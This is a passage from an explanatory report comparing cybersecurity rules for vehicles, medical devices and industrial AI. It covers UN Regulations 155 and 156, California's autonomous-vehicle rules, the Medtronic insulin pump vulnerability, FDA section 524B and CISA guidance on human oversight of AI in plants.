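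Following EN 50742 will help once the Official Journal cites it, but the maker still chooses the security level based on its own threat assessment. Two makers of similar vehicles could in good faith choose SRSL2 and SRSL3. One might treat the customer's firewall as part of the protection, while the other assumes that some customers will put the console on the open internet, as the integrator did in the earlier example. The second assumption is safer because the regulation requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, and putting the console on the open internet is clearly foreseeable.

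Some cases seem clear even though "adequate" is vague. A password shared by the whole fleet does not adequately protect the detection distance, and neither does a safety controller that accepts any program the update server sends. A vehicle that checks the maker's signature and also needs a key turned on site would very likely pass. Reasonable inspectors could disagree about a vehicle that checks signatures but installs new safety software remotely, with nobody present.

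The maker has to meet the requirements when it puts the vehicle on the market, but protection that was adequate then can become inadequate later. If somebody breaks the signature method after six years, a vehicle that complied when it was sold may be dangerous. National authorities can require a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a product that presents a risk even though it complies. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. For an ordinary driverless truck, such an inquiry may be the first time anyone outside the company examines how well it protected the vehicle's settings.

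## Rules for vehicles, medical devices and infrastructure

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, including the EU's members, an authority checks the cyber security of each type of vehicle before sale and must refuse approval if the maker falls short. In the United States, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must satisfy the FDA on cyber security before sale. Security agencies from seven countries have published voluntary advice on AI in power stations, waterworks and factories.

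### What a car maker has to show

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, administers a 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to cars, buses, trucks, trailers, motorcycles and similar light vehicles that contain at least one electronic control unit. The United States has not joined the agreement, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

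The maker needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and manage risks and watch for attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The processes must cover suppliers, which matters because the researchers who took over the Jeep in 2015 got in through a system designed by a supplier. The processes must also continue after production ends, for as long as any vehicle of that type is in use.

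The maker also needs approval for each type of vehicle. It has to assess the risks, including every threat listed in the regulation's annex, then protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated high. This saves effort, but if the maker wrongly rates a risk as low, the authority may never test the protection against it.

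Because an approval in one country is recognised in others, a manufacturer could seek approval from a lenient authority. To discourage this, authorities must share their methods and approvals through a common database, and other countries can object.

After approval, the maker reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the maker may then lose its approvals. Losing them would stop sales of new cars but wouldn't repair those already on the road.

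### Remote commands under Regulation 155

The annex pairs each threat with a measure. Several entries concern the ways in which somebody could change a car's safety from a distance.

| Threat | Required measure |
|---|---|
| Staff abuse their access to the maker's servers | Controls that minimise insider attacks |
| Somebody manipulates functions for operating the vehicle remotely, such as an immobiliser | Security controls on systems with remote access |
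| Somebody falsifies settings such as brake data or the airbag threshold | Access control for data and code |
| Somebody steals the keys that sign updates | Controls on how keys are stored |
| Somebody replays an old message to install older software | The vehicle checks that messages are authentic and unaltered |

The entry on brake data and airbags comes closest to the idea of a safety-relevant setting. Its measure, like the others, restricts who can make a change but not what a valid command may do. The EU's machinery regulation does limit what a remote supervisor's commands may do.

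The measure against replay is not enough by itself, because a replayed message is still authentic and unaltered. The regulation partly covers such gaps: if a listed measure is not sufficient for a risk, the maker must add another suitable one, such as numbering the messages. The same clause could support a demand for hard limits on brake settings, but an authority would have to decide that access control alone was not enough.

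### Software updates under Regulation 156

A software update can change a car's behaviour more than any single command, so UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers updates and the maker's system for managing them. Its original scope, in the text reproduced by Glama, includes tractors and towed farm equipment but not motorcycles, so the two regulations don't cover quite the same vehicles. According to the software company itemis, No 156 applies to updates made by cable in a workshop as well as over the air.

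The vehicle maker must deliver updates securely so that nobody can forge or alter them. Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering firm, adds that the vehicle must protect its software identification numbers and let an inspector read them. The maker must know which software versions each number covers and decide whether each update affects the vehicle's approval.

Over-the-air updates must meet further conditions, according to Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis. The car must have enough power to finish the update and be able to return to its previous version if the update fails. If updating on the move may be unsafe, the car must not be drivable while the update runs. The maker must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take. This last requirement concerns only information, while the Cyber Resilience Act also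 lets users postpone an update.

Regulation 156 would not reliably have stopped an update like Volvo's in 2025. It requires the maker to confirm that it has adequately verified and validated an update, but careful testers can still miss a brake fault that appears only on a long descent in certain driving modes. The identification numbers would help afterwards by letting the maker find the affected cars quickly. Makers may soon have to adapt their update systems again in connection with a newer series of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to amend WP.29/2025/142*, 2025).

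### The people who assist driverless cars

When a driverless car cannot handle a situation, someone in a control room may help. A remote driver steers the car over the network, while a remote assistant leaves the driving to the software but can give it information or trigger certain functions. In The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, a trucking company describes assistants who can switch on a truck's hazard lights or help shut it down when a police officer asks.

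California finalised detailed rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules set standards for the licences, permits and training of remote drivers and assistants. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits and for the safety case, the maker's documented argument that its vehicles are safe. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission.

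Makers may not own the vehicles for long, so the rules also have to separate makers' duties from buyers' duties. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV defines an "end user" as anyone who owns or leases the vehicle and did not make its driving system.

Licences and training reduce mistakes by honest staff, but they don't stop a thief who has an assistant's password. A designer therefore still has to decide what each assistant's account can do. An assistant who only confirms that a lane is open should not have an account that can shut the vehicle down, and no assistant should be able to make the car ignore a pedestrian.

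Emergencies create another remote channel. Since 1 July 2026 local officials in California can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave, according to Automotive Fleet. That is too short for the double approval that suits a change to a warehouse speed limit. The company has to prepare the command in advance, limit it to leaving an area safely, and verify that the order comes from an official. Particle News' *California Lets Police Cite AV Manufacturers for Driverless Car Violations* reports that the cars must also have a manual override for first responders, and that companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. An override inside the car is less exposed than one on a server, because a person has to reach the car to use it.

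In California, police can cite a company for its autonomous cars' traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather in which it operates. These limits are useful after a security failure because they let the state respond without banning the whole fleet.

US federal rules are less developed. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA is preparing requirements for how driverless cars behave and relies on recalls and other enforcement in the meantime. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight safety standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* adds that the exemption lets the agency set operating conditions and update them as the technology matures, and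 that Zoox still needs state permission.

### The Medtronic insulin pumps

On 27 June 2019 the FDA warned patients that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). The pump could then deliver too much insulin, which causes low blood sugar, or stop delivering it, which can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

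Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps exchanged radio messages with glucose meters and other devices. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-10964*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, the protocol did not properly authenticate the sender or check what the sender was allowed to do. An attacker could also record messages and replay them. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. The attacker had to be near the patient and could not attack over the internet.

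Medtronic identified the flaw from earlier work by outside researchers, according to SecurityWeek's *Some Medtronic Insulin Pumps Vulnerable to Hacker Attacks*. The company could not update the affected pumps to fix it, so it offered patients other models. The American Hospital Association's *Certain Medtronic insulin pumps recalled due to cybersecurity risk* (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients were using the affected pumps. The FDA knew of no one harmed by such an attack.

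The FDA told patients waiting for replacement pumps to watch their blood sugar closely, cancel doses they had not intended and keep the pump's serial number private. This was sensible advice, but it left patients to make up for a missing check in the radio link. The FDA record *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Veo Insulin Pump* (2020) gives the cause as "Device Design" and lists 68,598 pumps. Medtronic notified customers again in January 2023, three and a half years after the first warning, and the record still shows the recall as open.

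An insulin pump is more difficult to protect with hard limits than a warehouse vehicle. A vehicle can accept any remote request to slow down, but a pump can't safely accept every request to deliver less insulin, because too little can kill the user, as can too much. The designer can store a maximum dose and a range for the background flow where radio messages can't change them. Doses within those limits can still cause harm, because the right dose depends on the patient and what they have just eaten. Changing the settings should therefore also require a physical button press on the pump.

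### Section 524B

The FDA had published guidance on device security since 2014, but it wasn't binding on manufacturers. In December 2022, Congress added binding requirements as section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. They apply to anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

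Under FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), Bluetooth or a USB port used only for servicing is enough to meet the second condition, because a device that can connect may end up connected even if its maker did not intend it. A pump like Medtronic's would therefore very probably count.

The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way to work with researchers who report them. It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and the systems it depends on, such as the update server, are secure. It must also list the device's software components, including those written by others, so that hospitals can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects their devices.

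The maker must offer updates on a regular cycle that it can justify for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not urgent, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA expects the cycle to depend partly on risk, so a connected surgical robot would usually need updates more often than a thermometer. A new pump that nobody could update would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to provide updates.

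The FDA checks the documents before it authorises the device. Many makers use a route that requires them to show only that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the FDA considers new security risks on this route too. In its example, alarm software for a nursing station carries more risk than the older product because it lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. If the maker's data did not address the threat, the FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent, because hospital staff need accurate alarms to monitor patients.

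Breaking the duty to keep a device secure and provide updates is now a prohibited act under the same law. However, section 524B applies only when a device needs an application. It covers a pump already on the market only if the maker has modified it in a way that requires a new application. The FDA's advice still covers devices that need no application.

### What the FDA advises designers to build

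The FDA issued its current guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the changes as minor and made to match new rules on quality management. Device makers may use other methods that satisfy the law, but in practice the guidance shows what reviewers will look for.

Its advice on design is more specific than the UN's annex for cars. A device should block anything that is not expressly permitted. Somebody who steals a patient's login should not be able to change dose limits that only clinicians may set. Critical commands need protection against replay attacks, and units should not all have the same password.

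Several FDA recommendations address problems like Medtronic's. If a command from an unauthenticated user could cause harm, the agency recommends requiring an additional physical action, such as pressing a switch. It advises against using serial numbers as secret keys, because patients may disclose them and a recall may publish them. It also recommends that makers design the system so that an attacker who takes complete control of one device can't obtain the keys to others.

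The guidance also corrects the common mistake of relying on ordinary checksums to detect tampering. A cyclic redundancy check, one such checksum, detects accidental errors caused by things like radio noise, but an attacker can alter the data and calculate a new checksum to match. Designers who need to detect tampering have to use a cryptographic signature or something similar.

The FDA states that no device can be completely secure. It asks manufacturers to tell users when support will end and to explain in advance how the risks will then transfer to them. This is more honest than not telling them, but a patient who depends on a pump may not be able to do much about the risk.

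### AI in industrial plants

CISA and eight partner agencies, including Australia's, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It is for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a waterworks rents a vendor-hosted AI model that recommends chlorine doses. Under the guidance, the plant sends sensor readings to the model but gives it no lasting connection into the plant. An operator reads each recommendation and decides whether to enter it. If the vendor later needs remote access for maintenance, it must use routes the plant has already approved, such as a jump host or a buffer network between the office and the plant. The plant's logs should record the AI system under its own identity.

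A model that adjusts a dose every second can't wait for an operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC do not forbid such systems in their guidance, but they advise limiting AI's direct control without human involvement and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where a model does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person.

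The waterworks should also decide in advance how poorly the model may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, so staff would need to practise dosing by hand for the manual fallback to work.

Operators should also control when AI features are on or off, and the agencies suggest writing this into the contract with the vendor. The off switch needs careful design because using it can override a safety control. If the warehouse vehicle uses a camera model to detect crouching people, disabling the model leaves only the laser scanner to protect them. The vehicle should then slow down automatically, and nobody should be able to switch the model off from a console without the usual approvals.

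The advice to keep language models out of safety decisions rests partly on their tendency to produce plausible but false answers. A confident but false report of a tank's pressure could lead an operator to keep a dangerous process running.

This guidance is voluntary. Designers appear in it mainly as vendors from whom operators should demand information and control. A national grid company can probably insist on both, but a small town's waterworks may have to accept the product as sold. If the designer built no off switch, a contract clause won't add one. Other laws, such as the EU's product rules, may still bind the designer.

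### The sectors compared

| | Vehicles | Medical devices | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | UN regulations bind makers where countries apply them; California's rules bind companies that operate there | Section 524B binds makers; FDA guidance does not | The 2025 guidance binds nobody |
| Approval before sale | An authority checks documents and tests a vehicle | The FDA reviews documents for devices that need an application | The guidance provides for none |
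| Duty to update | Makers must deal with threats in a reasonable time while vehicles of the type remain in use | Makers must offer regular updates, and urgent ones as soon as possible | Advice to operators to update AI models regularly |
| Emergency access | Regulation 155 has no specific rule; California requires support for first responders | Section 524B has no specific rule; the FDA asks makers to describe protections such as a backup mode | Advice to keep a fallback and plan how to bypass the AI |
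| Remedy after failure | Withdrawal of approval, recalls, or limits on a fleet | Recall, and enforcement if the maker broke section 524B | The operator's own incident plan and contracts |

Differences between plants justify giving infrastructure operators duties. A carmaker sells thousands of identical cars, so one test covers them all, whereas every waterworks has its own pipes, controllers and staff, and only the operator knows the whole plant. But these differences don't explain why the designers of shared components should have fewer duties than the maker of a medical pump or a car. The controllers inside the plants are mass-produced too, and an authority could examine their default passwords and update methods once on behalf of all customers.

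Emergency access has the weakest rules of the areas in the table. Hospitals have developed detailed rules for opening a patient's records in an emergency, but device rules give designers much less guidance on emergencies in which a nurse or fire officer has to override the device itself.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

If the warehouse vehicle's maker adapts it to carry parcels along pavements at 1.5 metres per second, it will meet children, dogs and people who cannot see it coming, none of whom its owner can train. It probably belongs to none of the vehicle categories in Regulation 155, because its maker did not build it as a road vehicle. Section 524B probably doesn't apply either, because carrying medicines would not make the robot a medical device. The guidance on industrial AI is for plant operators.

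In the EU, the machinery regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act would cover most of the gap, although the maker of an ordinary robot would usually assess its own compliance. In the United States, the maker would probably face mainly state and local rules on where such robots may go, along with legal claims or a recall after someone was hurt.

If the maker of a pavement delivery robot built a larger version for the road, that version could need approval under Regulation 155, with an outside authority examining how it protects the brake settings. The pavement robot might have the same console and the same flaw without anyone outside the company examining it. A city that licenses delivery robots could ask for much of what a car maker has to produce: the risk assessment, security test results, a list of everyone who can change the detection distance, and a yearly report on attacks.
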